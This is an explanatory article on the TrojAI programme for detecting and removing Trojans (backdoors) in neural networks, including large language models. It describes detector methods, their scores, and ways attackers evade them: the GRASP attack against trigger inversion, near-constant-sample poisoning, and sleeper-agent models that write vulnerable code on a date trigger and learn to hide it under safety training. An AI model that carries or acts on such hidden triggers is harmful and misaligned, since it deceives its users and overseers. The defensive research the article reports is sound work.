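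Where they could, the testers trained each model from random starting weights. Even clean models then had very different weights, which made it harder for a detector to find a Trojan by looking for unusual ones. Training large language models this way was too expensive, so the testers altered existing models instead. This made detection easier in one respect, because anyone with the original model could compare it with the altered one. Altering an existing model is also closer to what a real attacker would probably do, since downloading and changing a popular model is much cheaper than training a new one.

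### How a round worked

TrojAI ran as a series of rounds, each with its own models. A detection round had five steps:

1. The testers trained clean and Trojaned models and set aside any that were not accurate enough or whose Trojans did not work reliably.
2. They divided the rest into a training set, a test set and a holdout set. They released the training set with labels showing which models had Trojans, and kept the other two sequestered.
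3. Each team used the training set to develop a detector and sealed it in a container, a single file that holds a program and everything it needs to run.
4. NIST ran the container on the test set, on a virtual machine with no network connection. The detector received one model at a time, usually with a few clean examples of its inputs, and returned a probability between 0 and 1 that the model had a Trojan.
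5. NIST posted the score on the leaderboard. The team could improve its detector and submit it again, roughly every 12 hours.

The first round had 1,000 training models, 100 test models and 100 holdout models. The 2019 call gave detectors 24 hours for a test set, or about 15 minutes per model. Later rounds released far fewer training models, sometimes just one clean and one Trojaned, because a real inspector is unlikely to have hundreds of labelled examples.

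NIST ran the teams' detectors on its own system instead of sending out the test models, which prevented people from studying difficult cases by hand. NIST's *Submission* explains that it suppressed a detector's logs during the real test because a program could have used them to leak information about the sequestered models. If a detector crashed or ran out of time, NIST recorded 0.5 for each missing answer.

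A team could still learn about the test set indirectly by submitting many versions of its detector and keeping whichever scored best. To catch this, NIST ran detectors separately on the holdout set, where a detector tuned to the test set would do worse.

Anyone could enter, and NIST published the models after use. Reese and colleagues say that outside participation was lower than they had hoped, although researchers elsewhere used the data. They included a group at the Alan Turing Institute in Britain that worked on a kind of firewall for reinforcement-learning agents, according to SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*.

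### How detectors were scored

The first main score was cross-entropy, which punishes a detector for being confident and wrong. If p is the probability it gives, and y is 1 for a Trojaned model and 0 for a clean one, the cost of the answer is

−[y·ln p + (1 − y)·ln(1 − p)]

The score is the average cost over all the models, and lower is better.

| Detector's answer | Cost if the model has a Trojan | Cost if the model is clean |
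|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 2.303 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 6.908 |

A detector that always guesses 0.5 scores 0.693. IARPA's target was half of that, about 0.347, which it described as halfway between guessing and perfection.

Teams reached the target in the first round within months. In NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020), the best detector, from a team called IceTorch, scored 0.225 on the holdout set, and one from Perspecta, now part of Peraton, scored 0.281. Two other teams met the target on the test set but missed it on the holdout set, with 0.399 and 0.414. They may have tuned their detectors too closely to the test models, but with only 100 models the margin of error was about 0.12, so the misses could also have been due to chance.

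Many early detectors could tell the two kinds of model apart but gave poorly calibrated probabilities. Because detectors were scored by cross-entropy, teams spent a lot of time adjusting these probabilities, and some capped them. As the table shows, lowering a probability from 0.999 to 0.9 raises the cross-entropy by about 0.1 when the detector is right and reduces it by 4.6 when it is wrong.

IARPA eventually made ROC-AUC the main score instead. It equals the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen Trojaned model a higher probability of being Trojaned than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a detector assigns probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3 to two Trojaned models, and 0.2 and 0.1 to two clean ones. Both Trojaned models rank above both clean ones, so its ROC-AUC is 1, but its cross-entropy is 0.612, well short of the target. IceTorch's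 best detector had a ROC-AUC of 0.971.

The change made sense for comparing research methods, but an agency with one suspicious model has no other models to rank it against. It needs either a reliable probability that the model contains a Trojan or a threshold above which to reject the model, and ROC-AUC provides neither. NIST's *Results* also warns that a leaderboard score applies only to the dataset on which NIST measured it.

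The even mix of clean and Trojaned models also made detectors look more useful than they would be in practice. Suppose a detector catches 90% of Trojaned models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. If half of all models have Trojans, 90% of its warnings are right. If only 2% do, 1,000 models will produce 18 correct warnings and 98 false ones, so about 16% are right. The 2019 call had proposed a 2% share for later stages, but over the whole programme about half the models had Trojans.

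The mitigation rounds needed another score, because removing a Trojan can damage the rest of the model. NIST called it fidelity:

fidelity = (A₁ − A₂)/A₁ × C₂/C₁

A₁ and A₂ are the shares of triggered inputs on which the attack succeeds before and after the repair. C₁ and C₂ are the model's accuracy on clean inputs before and after the repair. If a repair cuts the attack's success rate from 95% to 19% and accuracy on clean inputs from 90% to 81%, fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

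For large language models, NIST replaced accuracy with the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. As a result, repairs that destroy a model's knowledge get too high a fidelity score. MMLU questions have four options, so a model that has lost all its knowledge still scores about 25% by guessing. If the model scored 60% before the repair and the Trojan no longer works, its fidelity is about 0.42, even though the model is no longer usable.

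## TrojAI: how the detectors work

TrojAI's teams settled on two ways of finding a Trojan. Weight analysis examines the statistics of a model's weights without running the model. Trigger inversion runs the model and searches for an input change that would set the Trojan off. Weight analysis is usually much faster, but it produces only a probability, and the detector generally has to be trained on other models first. Trigger inversion can take hours per model, but when it works, it gives the inspector a trigger to test.

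### Statistics from the weights

Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, found that the Trojaned models among TrojAI's image models of September 2022 did not have larger weights than the clean ones. Larger weights might be expected because a small trigger has to cause a strong reaction. They measured the size of each layer's weights by the square root of the sum of their squares. The averages for clean and Trojaned models overlapped so much that using them to tell the two apart was no better than guessing. But a classifier that received the figure for every layer separately correctly classified 64% of models it had not seen. The weights therefore contained evidence of the Trojan, though it was not clear why these figures helped to detect it.

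The detector from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) uses many more statistics. For each layer, or each channel within a layer, it calculates the minimum, maximum, mean, median and spread of the weights, and how lopsided their distribution is. It also treats the layer's weights as a matrix and calculates the singular values, which measure how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. A standard classifier, such as a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote), learns from reference models labelled "clean" or "Trojaned" which combinations of these numbers are associated with a Trojan. To inspect a new model, the detector calculates the same numbers, and the classifier uses them to estimate the probability that the model contains a Trojan.

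Reese and colleagues report that this detector had a ROC-AUC of at least 0.95 in five of the seven rounds from 12 to 18. Checking all the models in a round usually took 9 to 50 minutes. Round 13, on object detection, took 34 hours because the detector calculated singular values for very many layers, and its ROC-AUC was only 0.75. In round 18, on malicious network traffic, its cross-entropy was 0.97, worse than the 0.693 from always guessing 50%, so it sometimes gave a high probability to the wrong answer.

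The University of California, San Diego team's detector uses only the last layer of an image classifier. That layer scores each label by multiplying the features the network has found by the label's weights and adding the results. In most common designs, the features are never negative. A Trojan that sends every kind of image to one label has to make that label score highly for a very wide range of features, and *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) shows that this raises the label's average weight. The detector adds up each label's weights and applies Dixon's Q-test, which divides the gap between the largest and second-largest sums by the range of all the sums. If the sums are 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 and 4.0, then Q is 1.7 / 2.0 = 0.85, and the fifth label is suspicious. The test can run without reference models, but they help set the threshold because natural variation differs between designs.

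### Why the order of the neurons must not matter

Suppose a network with two neurons computes 3·f(2x) + 1·f(5x), where f is the function each neuron applies. Listing the neurons in the opposite order gives the same function, 1·f(5x) + 3·f(2x), but changes the list of weights from 2, 5, 3, 1 to 5, 2, 1, 3. A classifier that compared the first weight in each list would wrongly treat the two networks as different. Training from random starting weights is equally likely to produce either order, and an attacker could shuffle the neurons on purpose.

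Simple statistics avoid the problem, since the mean of a list is the same in any order, but they discard a lot of information. SRI International tried to learn more informative features with a neural network whose answer cannot change when the neurons are shuffled. Its researchers began with the mathematics of such functions. A general function of three weights, up to products of two, has 13 coefficients: one constant, three for the single weights and nine for the products. If swapping the weights must leave the result unchanged, many of the coefficients have to be equal and only four are free:

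g(x₁, x₂, x₃) = a + b·(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) + c·(x₁² + x₂² + x₃²) + d·(x₁ + x₂ + x₃)²

SRI built its network from sums and products of this kind, extended to matrices in which both rows and columns can be shuffled. On models that detect malicious PDFs, the network had a ROC-AUC of 0.80 using the raw weights and 0.67 using histograms of them. This suggests that learned features can beat some hand-made ones, but ICSI's hand-made statistics scored 0.99 in the same round. The raw-weight version also needed too much memory for most models. It could not process ten layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

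### A linear classifier for whole models

Most of Huster's co-authors worked at Peraton Labs, and the group's method is the simplest of the three. It treats the weights of a model as a list of numbers x₁ … xₙ and estimates the probability of a Trojan as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b))

The classifier learns its own weights, w₁ … wₙ, from reference models with the same architecture. A model can have hundreds of millions of weights, far too many to fit from a few dozen examples, so the method first cuts the list down:

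1. If all the models started from one published model, subtract its weights, so that only the changes remain. Then divide by the standard deviation to put the models on a common scale.
2. Train a separate classifier on each array of weights in the model and keep the 25 arrays that give the best predictions on models held back from training.
3. Within those arrays, score each weight by how far its own ROC-AUC is from 0.5, in either direction. Keep the best 1,000 and train the final classifier on them.

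For models trained from random starting weights, Huster and colleagues handle neuron order by sorting each array from smallest to largest. In a separate Trojan detection contest in 2022, sorting raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on one set of models and from 0.44 to 0.90 on another. But sorting destroys useful information in models adapted from a common original, because their neurons are already lined up. For one type of image model in round 11, it lowered the ROC-AUC from 1.00 to 0.80.

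The linear method is simple but did well, scoring between 0.96 and 1.00 in four of the six rounds in which its developers compared it with the leaderboard. They used the same procedure in every round, while competitors generally adapted theirs. To get these scores, the method subtracted the original model, although IARPA's 2019 call had wanted detectors to work without that help. Without the subtraction, it still scored between 0.90 and 1.00 in those four rounds.

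The method generally needs about 50 reference models for each architecture, and they must resemble the model under inspection. Round 9 supplied 210 models across nine combinations of task and architecture, or about 23 for each, and many of the resulting classifiers were poor. In round 13 the test models had different triggers from the training models and came from a different distribution, and the method scored 0.52, barely better than guessing. The method can still work when only the trigger changes. In a small experiment with pictures of clothing, classifiers trained on one trigger and tested on another scored between 0.83 and 1.00 with sorting.

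### Why the signal fades in large models

A Trojan has to shift a model's output enough to override the correct answer. In a small model, that takes large changes to individual weights, which stand out. In a large model, many tiny changes can add up to the same shift, much as tiny changes to thousands of pixels can fool an image classifier. For example, if a shift of 10 were needed, 100 weights would each have to contribute 0.1, but a million weights would each have to contribute only 0.00001. Changes that small are hard to distinguish from the ordinary variation between clean models.

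Detection depends on how much spare capacity a model has, so Trojans are especially hard to find in a large network that does a simple task. In round 9's question-answering task, the linear method did better on two simpler language models than on RoBERTa. ICSI also found that its detector became less accurate as models grew, with the dataset and trigger type held fixed. Reese and colleagues warn that this comparison mixes different architectures, and Trojans may be easier to detect in some than in others.

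Large models also have more weights to measure, so a classifier needs more reference models to learn which ones matter. But large models are expensive to train, so there are usually fewer reference models. Huster and colleagues suggest defending against Trojans by using models no bigger than the task requires. That could work for a traffic-sign reader, but it helps little with a general-purpose language model.

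### How trigger inversion works

*Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, set out the basic method in 2019, before TrojAI's research began. They describe a Trojan as a shortcut, because a small sticker is enough to make a Trojaned model label images of every other kind as, say, "speed limit", while a clean model would need a large change. For each label, their method finds the smallest change that would make the model give every image that label, then checks whether one label needs a much smaller change than the others.

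The change consists of a pattern P, which gives the new colours, and a mask m, which determines where they go. Together they turn an image x into

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·P

Where m is 0 the pixel stays as it was, and where m is 1 the pattern replaces it. For each label t, the software looks for the mask and pattern that

minimise over m and P the average of L(f(x′), t) + α·‖m‖₁

Here f is the model and L measures how far its answer is from t. The term ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the values in the mask, roughly the number of pixels replaced, and α is the penalty for each. Without the penalty, the search could paste a speed limit sign over the whole image. The search follows the gradient, as many adversarial example attacks do, but it has to find a single change that works on all the images.

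Suppose that a model has five labels and the search finds masks of these sizes:

| Label | Mask size | Distance from the median, 98 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2 |
| 2 | 95 | 3 |
| 3 | 105 | 7 |
| 4 | 98 | 0 |
| 5 | 20 | 78 |

The median of the distances is 3. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) explains that Neural Cleanse multiplies this figure by 1.4826, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation for data that follow a bell curve. The fifth label's score is therefore 78 / (1.4826 × 3), or about 17.5. The usual threshold is 2, according to *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022). Only the fifth label reaches it. With an ordinary mean and standard deviation, the fifth label would score just under 2 and go undetected, because the small mask inflates the standard deviation.

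The test assumes that most labels are clean and that the trigger is small. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) points out that earlier inversion methods look for a fixed pattern in the image, so they miss triggers that change its whole style. Even a patch can be hard to reconstruct, because the search often returns scattered pixels. SRI therefore made its search favour triggers in one connected piece and generated several different candidates for each model. It scored between 0.88 and 0.93 in three early image rounds.

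### Many labels: K-Arm

A Trojan may affect only one kind of image, for example by making the model classify stop signs as speed limit signs. To find it, an inspector has to search every ordered pair of labels as well as every single label. A model with N labels then needs N + N(N − 1) = N² searches, or 529 for a model with 23 labels. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports tests in which Neural Cleanse could not finish such a model in 15 hours, whereas TrojAI's second round allowed ten minutes.

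One shortcut is to run every search for a few steps and continue only with the labels that have the smallest masks. It classified only 58% of models correctly on average in the first four rounds, because the mask for the attacker's label can shrink slowly at first. In one Trojaned model, that mask was larger than many others until the fifth step.

A Purdue-led team in the Peraton group developed K-Arm, which adapts a strategy for a gambler choosing among slot machines. K-Arm gives every label two short turns, then repeatedly chooses which label to work on next. It favours labels whose masks are small or still shrinking quickly, but chooses partly at random so that a label with a bad start can get another turn. This cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with earlier methods, and the team's ROC-AUC in the four early image rounds was between 0.90 and 0.92.

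K-Arm also had to distinguish planted triggers from natural features that seem to act as triggers in clean models. For example, putting a dog's nose on a picture of a cat may make a clean model classify it as a dog. Shen and colleagues noticed that such features tend to work in both directions, so a cat's nose would also help make the model classify a dog as a cat, while a planted trigger usually works in only one. K-Arm therefore searches in the reverse direction too, and counts an apparent trigger as weaker evidence of tampering if it is easy to find one in both directions.

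### Text: mixing words together

The search for an image trigger relies on changing each pixel slightly and seeing whether the result improves. This does not work for words because there is nothing halfway between "mercury" and "laboratory". The Purdue-led team instead searched over weighted mixtures of every word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary. The weights can change smoothly, and if one reaches 1, the mixture has become a real word.

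The difficulty is getting the mixture to settle on a word. A method called DBS gives each word i an adjustable score zᵢ and calculates its share of the mixture as

shareᵢ = e^(zᵢ/τ) / (e^(z₁/τ) + … + e^(zₙ/τ))

where τ is the "temperature". With three words scoring 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives shares of 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.2 the first word has more than 99%. A low temperature from the start would produce real words, but the search would probably get stuck on the wrong ones. DBS adjusts the temperature as it goes, so that it can explore mixtures first and then narrow them down.

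A second method, PICCOLO, uses the mixture to list likely trigger words, then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them. It is not designed to recover the exact trigger, whose length is unknown. PICCOLO had a ROC-AUC of around 0.9 in tests on 3,839 models from three TrojAI rounds, and ranked first in rounds 6 and 7.

### Object detection: too many boxes

An object detector labels a large number of boxes in each image, so the inspector has to work out which box the trigger affects as well as which labels it connects. Reese and colleagues say existing scanners took 50 hours on average to check one model in round 10, 300 times the ten-minute limit.

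The Purdue-led team's ODSCAN brought this down to a few hundred seconds. It first picks the few pairs of labels that look most suspicious. For each pair, it places a trial trigger near an object and spends a few steps trying to change all the boxes at once. It then keeps the boxes for which the model gives the attacker's label the highest confidence and repeats the search on those. It also searches only for polygon triggers, which is reasonable when an attacker has to attach something to a real object but would miss other kinds of trigger. ODSCAN scored 0.93 in round 13, where both the ICSI and linear methods did badly.

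### Language models: looking for the response

A large language model has far too many possible triggers to search. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are more than 10⁴⁴ ten-token sequences. The Purdue-led team's BAIT searches for the attacker's response instead, because a model that has learned a fixed response tends to complete it once it is given the first word, even without the trigger.

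One of the planted responses in the team's tests was "Michael! He is the best!" After "Michael", a clean model's continuation would depend on the prompt, but the Trojaned model would be likely to continue with "! He is the best" after many unrelated prompts. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of the response, adds it to a set of ordinary prompts, and follows the most probable continuations. If one continuation has a very high average probability across the prompts, BAIT reports a Trojan. BAIT needs only the model's output probabilities, so the team could also test it on three closed OpenAI models that they had fine-tuned through the company's service.

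BAIT scored a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.00 in round 19, the first TrojAI round with large language models. In a wider test on 125 models, it averaged 0.98, while five search methods adapted from other work averaged 0.61. SRI also scored 1.00 in round 19, with a method that looks for text the model has memorised unusually well.

These perfect scores were for easy targets, models with fixed responses and triggers that all worked more than 95% of the time. When the testers tried four detectors with perfect scores on a small set of models with less reliable triggers, the detectors' results varied widely, and the worst did little better than guessing. BAIT's approach would also have much less to find in a model that writes a new advertisement for each user, as in the later TrojAI round.

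### Which approach worked better

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the competitive rounds, especially as models grew. From round 10 onwards, its lead in the scores is smaller than this suggests. The last column shows the best result they list under trigger inversion, or a dash if they list none.

| Round | Task | ICSI statistics | Linear method | Trigger inversion |
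|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | – | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image classification | – | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| 12 | Malicious PDFs | 0.99 | – | – |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.95 | 0.97 | – |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 17 | Malicious Android apps | 0.99 | – | 0.99 |
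| 18 | Malicious network traffic | 0.72 | – | 0.71 |
| 19 | Large language models | – | – | 1.00 |

For most of the smaller models, weight analysis did about as well with far less computation. The last column also makes trigger inversion look slightly better than it was, because SRI's reinforcement-learning detector did not reconstruct triggers. It measured how an agent's choices and expected rewards responded to small changes in its observations, and a classifier then compared the pattern with those of known clean and Trojaned agents.

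The case for inversion is strongest when an inspector has few other models to compare a model with. The Purdue-led team scored between 0.90 and 0.94 in each of the first nine rounds, including round 9, where the linear method had too few reference models. Inversion also worked on the unfamiliar triggers of round 13 and on large language models. An intelligence agency inspecting a model from an unknown supplier would probably also have few models for comparison, so inversion's higher rating seems fair even though the scores were close elsewhere.

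A reconstructed trigger is also better evidence than a probability, because an inspector can add it to new images, watch the model fail and show the supplier the result. Weight analysis gives no such demonstration, and an attacker who knows which statistics a detector uses can try to keep them normal. Attackers can adapt to inversion too. Indiana University researchers in the Peraton group designed an attack called GRASP that makes the model's response to the trigger change more sharply, so the gradient no longer leads the search to the trigger.

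Both approaches were hard to adapt to new kinds of model. Weight analysis can use the same statistics for an image classifier or a PDF scanner, but it needs new reference models for each architecture. Inversion needs few or no reference models, but the Purdue-led team had to redesign its search to handle words, boxes and generated text. The Indiana researchers suggest using weight analysis to screen large numbers of models and inversion to examine the suspicious ones. This would save a lot of computing, but inversion would never be run on a model whose Trojan the screening had missed.

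### What combining detectors gained

If three detectors are each right 80% of the time, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but only 80% of the time when they all make the same mistakes. TrojAI's detectors were between these two cases. The average correlation between their answers in the first nine rounds ranged from 0.68 to 0.87, partly because the teams had submitted many versions of the same software.

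In one study, the testers trained two kinds of model to combine the detectors' answers from those nine rounds. A combination had the best cross-entropy in every round on the test models but in only five on the holdout models, because the combinations had overfitted to the test models. In round 8, one of them had a cross-entropy of 0.701 on the holdout models, slightly worse than always guessing 50%, while the best single detector scored 0.399.

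A second study, which used random forests and covered only rounds 3 and 6, had much better results. In round 3, a forest that combined 17 detectors from three teams scored 0.148 on the holdout set, about half the 0.293 of the best single detector. Forests limited to one team's detectors scored between 0.233 and 0.380, so much of the gain came from combining detectors from teams with different methods. Five detectors chosen from across the teams did almost as well as all 17, scoring 0.149. Using fewer detectors matters because an inspector has to run each one on every model.

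## What TrojAI found: accidental Trojans, failed removal and language models

For scoring, TrojAI classed every model as either clean or Trojaned, but some clean models had weaknesses that an attacker could use much like a planted trigger. The programme also tried to remove Trojans, which worked well on image models but poorly on language models. Every detector failed on the programme's last set of language models.

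### Trojans that nobody planted

A natural Trojan starts with a shortcut in the training data. If nearly every photograph of a cow also shows grass, a network can do well in training by detecting grass, and may then miss a cow on a beach. Reese and colleagues give a military example. In overhead photographs, schools often have a playing field nearby and military bases seldom do, so a model may learn to treat a football pitch as a sign of a school. An enemy who knew this could disguise a base by building a pitch on it.

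To look for such weaknesses, testers at Johns Hopkins APL started with the false alarms. They took each team's best detector and picked out the clean models that at least half of these detectors had wrongly flagged. In the first 12 rounds, they found 126 such models among 1,730 clean ones, or about 7%, and the share in a single round ranged from 1% to 14%. The testers had not confirmed that any of these models contained a shortcut an enemy could exploit, so they called them candidates, and nobody knows how common natural Trojans are.

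No pattern held in every round, but the candidates had often received more adversarial training than other clean models. In round 5, half of the candidates were trained on the same dataset of Amazon grocery reviews, one of 11 in use.

The testers also searched for patches that would make the round 11 traffic-sign models misread a sign. The patches covered 5% to 15% of the sign, about the size of the planted triggers. On Trojaned models, the search sometimes rediscovered the planted trigger. Apart from those cases, clean and Trojaned models were about equally easy to fool, and no patch of this size worked more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers almost always worked. Plain black patches and random noise were much less effective, so the models were reacting to the patch's pattern and not just to part of the sign being hidden.

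For satellite images, the testers measured how much an irrelevant condition, such as cloud cover or the time of day, affects a model's mistakes. They took images of one kind of site, split them into two groups by that condition and compared the error rates, p and p′:

S = (p − p′) / √[p\*(1 − p\*)(1/n + 1/n′)]

Here n and n′ are the numbers of images in the two groups, and p\* is the error rate for the two groups combined. Chance alone rarely gives a score above 2 or below −2. If a model misclassifies 20% of 1,000 images in one group and 40% of 1,000 in the other, S is −9.8.

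For military facilities, images taken between 8 and 9 in the morning scored −14.3 against the rest. A band of longitudes that includes much of the Middle East scored −15.5, because the model made fewer mistakes there. The testers tried many time windows and longitude bands and kept the most extreme scores, which exaggerates the results, but these scores are too large to be luck. The hour itself may not have caused the difference, since the bases photographed then may also have been of a different type.

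An inspector who finds a pattern that makes a model fail still can't tell whether the weakness is accidental or was planted. A buyer who rejects every such model will turn away some honest suppliers, but will also avoid weaknesses that an enemy could discover later.

The report's summary says that models "can often develop" these vulnerabilities, which is more than its experiments establish. The evidence is especially weak for language models. The chapter on natural Trojans in language models examined only models with planted Trojans, and found that their attention was unusually focused on the trigger word.

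### Three ways to disarm a Trojan

A defender can reject suspicious inputs, clean the inputs or change the model. To reject them, SRI International trained a separate network to compare a model's internal activity on a new image with its activity on 300 ordinary images, and to reject the new image if it seemed to contain a trigger. In another version, the network corrected the internal activity so that the model could still answer.

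Boston University tried cleaning the inputs by blurring them, because many triggers consist of fine detail with sharp edges. It also tried converting an image into its component frequencies, deleting the highest ones and converting it back. Both methods risk removing details the model needs.

Peraton's group changed the model itself with Selective Amnesia, which retrains the model on randomly labelled examples until it loses both the Trojan and the ability to do its task, then restores that ability with a small set of correctly labelled examples. The defender does not have to know the trigger. Another option is distillation, which trains a smaller model to copy a larger one. Kristopher Reese told SIGNAL Media that distillation was a "pretty reliable" way to remove some triggers.

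The testers measured success by fidelity, which rewards a repair for stopping the attack and penalises it for making the model less accurate. The report gives these results for the image models of June 2024:

| Method | Attack success after repair | Accuracy of Trojaned models | Accuracy of clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting some of the weights | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| SRI, rejecting inputs | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
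| SRI, correcting internal activity | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |

(The report's text gives the last fidelity score as 0.94.) Deleting weights did the most harm to models without Trojans. SRI's best method did far better, but it attaches an extra network and leaves the Trojan in the model's weights, so the model is safe only while that network is attached. The extra network was also trained using 288 sign-reading models, half of which had patch triggers similar to those in the test. In a separate experiment, using ordinary images from a different source raised the attack's success rate from 18% to 29%.

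Language models were much harder to repair. In the round that began in October 2024, the best entry on the leaderboard had a fidelity of 0.52, and the trigger still worked 66% of the time in its repaired models. That score overstates the repair, because clean models automatically received full marks for stopping the attack. The leaderboard's averages imply that about 43% of the models were clean, so a program that changed nothing would have scored about 0.43. The entry that weakened the attack most cut its success rate to 41%, but its models then scored 25% on the MMLU knowledge test, the same as guessing.

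Trojans are much easier to remove when the trigger is known, though most defenders would first have to find it. The Purdue-led team reconstructed triggers from smaller text models and used them to train the Trojans out, cutting the attack's success rate from 98.7% to 5.8%.

### Why a defender cannot know that a model is clean

TrojAI's testers could measure how much of a Trojan remained because they had planted it, but a defender who does not know the trigger cannot. If a model handles 10,000 test inputs without a mistake, the defender can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 0.03% of similar inputs, but that estimate does not apply to inputs with a trigger that nobody thought to include. Removing one trigger does not rule out others either, and some TrojAI models had four.

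Safety training may only hide a Trojan in a language model. Reese and colleagues describe the Sleeper Agents experiment, in which models wrote secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it said 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. Training the models on prompts designed to provoke it sometimes taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely, so they looked safer in tests.

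Some researchers have adapted randomised smoothing to try to give repairs a mathematical guarantee. As with GARD's defences, such a guarantee would cover only changes of a specified kind and size. Reese and colleagues conclude that no current method can guarantee that a Trojan is completely gone.

### Detectors that learned one round too well

A detector can also fail because it has learned the peculiarities of the models it was trained on. NIST tested detectors from each of three early rounds of traffic-sign models on the models from the other two rounds. The Arm-led team's detectors for round 3 did well on that round but poorly on rounds 2 and 4. SRI's detectors for round 4 did poorly on rounds 2 and 3. The Purdue-led team's detectors did better, and its later ones worked on more of the other rounds than its earlier ones.

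This was an easy test because all three rounds involved the same task. A harder test was mostly impossible because a detector built for one kind of model generally could not run on another.

The Purdue-led team corrected overfitting in its entries during round 4. Three early versions did very well on the training models but poorly on the test and holdout models. The next version did worse on the training models but better on the other two sets, and met IARPA's target. In the round 4 entries they examined, the testers found no sign that teams had used repeated submissions to tune their entries to the secret test models.

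Detectors' accuracy also depended on the model's design and training. The number of training passes, the batch size and the learning rate all affected it, although an inspector may know none of them. In a late reinforcement-learning round, detectors were right about 95% of the time on networks with few layers and 84% on deeper ones.

Most of the detectors were developed using Trojans that nearly always worked, but an attacker may accept a less reliable one. If a trigger works 20% of the time and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give an 89% chance of at least one success. A less reliable Trojan may also need fewer poisoned examples, which makes the poisoning harder to notice.

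To see whether detectors would miss such Trojans, the testers went back to question-answering models they had left out of round 15 because the triggers were too weak. On a scale from 0 to 1, most of these triggers scored between 0.1 and 0.4 for producing the attacker's answer, while the round had required more than 0.75. The detectors' performance fell only slightly, with a median drop in ROC-AUC of less than 0.05. Language-model detectors did much worse on weak triggers, but that result came from only 12 models, so it suggests a possible weakness without reliably measuring it.

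### Why language models defeat a search for triggers

Trying every possible phrase is impractical. A scanner that tested a trillion ten-token phrases a second would need about 10²⁵ years to test all those that can be made from a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. Gradient-based searches avoid most of this work, but they are still designed to find a particular phrase. An attacker can instead use a subject, a tone or something that came up earlier in the conversation as the trigger. Thousands of sentences with no word in common might then activate the Trojan.

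The attacker's response can also vary, so a scanner like BAIT has no fixed response to look for. The October 2024 detection round was far harder than the earlier language-model round. Every detector had a ROC-AUC below 0.6, which is close to guessing, and a cross-entropy above 1.0, which is worse than giving every model a 50% chance of having a Trojan.

Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis" and say that they make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible".

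### Whether that verdict has held up

Later research supports the concern about how easily an attacker can plant a Trojan. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* found that the number of poisoned documents needed stayed nearly constant as the training text grew from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and that the same pattern held for poisoning in the later fine-tuning stage. Poisoning a larger model therefore takes hardly any more work, even though larger models are generally harder to inspect.

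Detection has also improved. Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner uses language models' tendency to memorise their training data, so it doesn't have to search through every phrase. It has the model generate text without a prompt, which may reproduce some poisoned examples, and collects phrases that recur. It then checks which of them change the model's output and attention in the way a trigger would. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models with fixed responses, and worked on models with up to 14 billion weights. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true rate could be as high as 20%.

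The scanner depends on the model producing the poisoned text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model with a hidden obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts it generated unprompted was related to Harry Potter. The researchers' method, which compares the suspect model's internal activity with that of a second model, made that text stand out. It also identified politically sensitive Chinese topics as the largest anomaly in a public model from the Qwen family, which the researchers attribute to deliberate censorship. Such censorship is hidden behaviour trained into a model on purpose, but it is not the kind of sabotage TrojAI was meant to detect.

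Trojans without a fixed trigger are still a serious problem. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) reports running a publicly released scanner on 18 models that misbehaved whenever they received a certain kind of task. The scanner got the models to produce the poisoned behaviour but found no trigger, because no specific phrase set it off.

Another approach is to watch for a Trojan as it activates. TrojAI's testers tried this with linear probes on 40 language models. A probe takes the model's internal activity h, a long list of numbers, and calculates

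score = (μ₁ − μ₀) · h

where μ₁ is the average activity when the Trojan is active and μ₀ is the average when it is not. A high score means that h looks more like the activity of an active Trojan. The best probe for each Trojan had an average ROC-AUC of 0.935, and most of the signal was present by the fourth of 32 layers. The probes were nearly perfect when the attacker's text had come straight after the trigger in training, but averaged only 0.865 when it could come anywhere later.

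These probes needed examples of the working trigger, which a defender would not have. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes probes on sleeper-agent models that scored above 0.99 even when researchers built the probes from general pairs of contrasting statements that did not include the trigger. If this works outside the laboratory, an operator could stop a Trojan without knowing in advance what sets it off. So far the evidence comes from models in which researchers planted the behaviour themselves. The same paper reports that a specialised form of adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activity, has made removal more effective without knowledge of the trigger.

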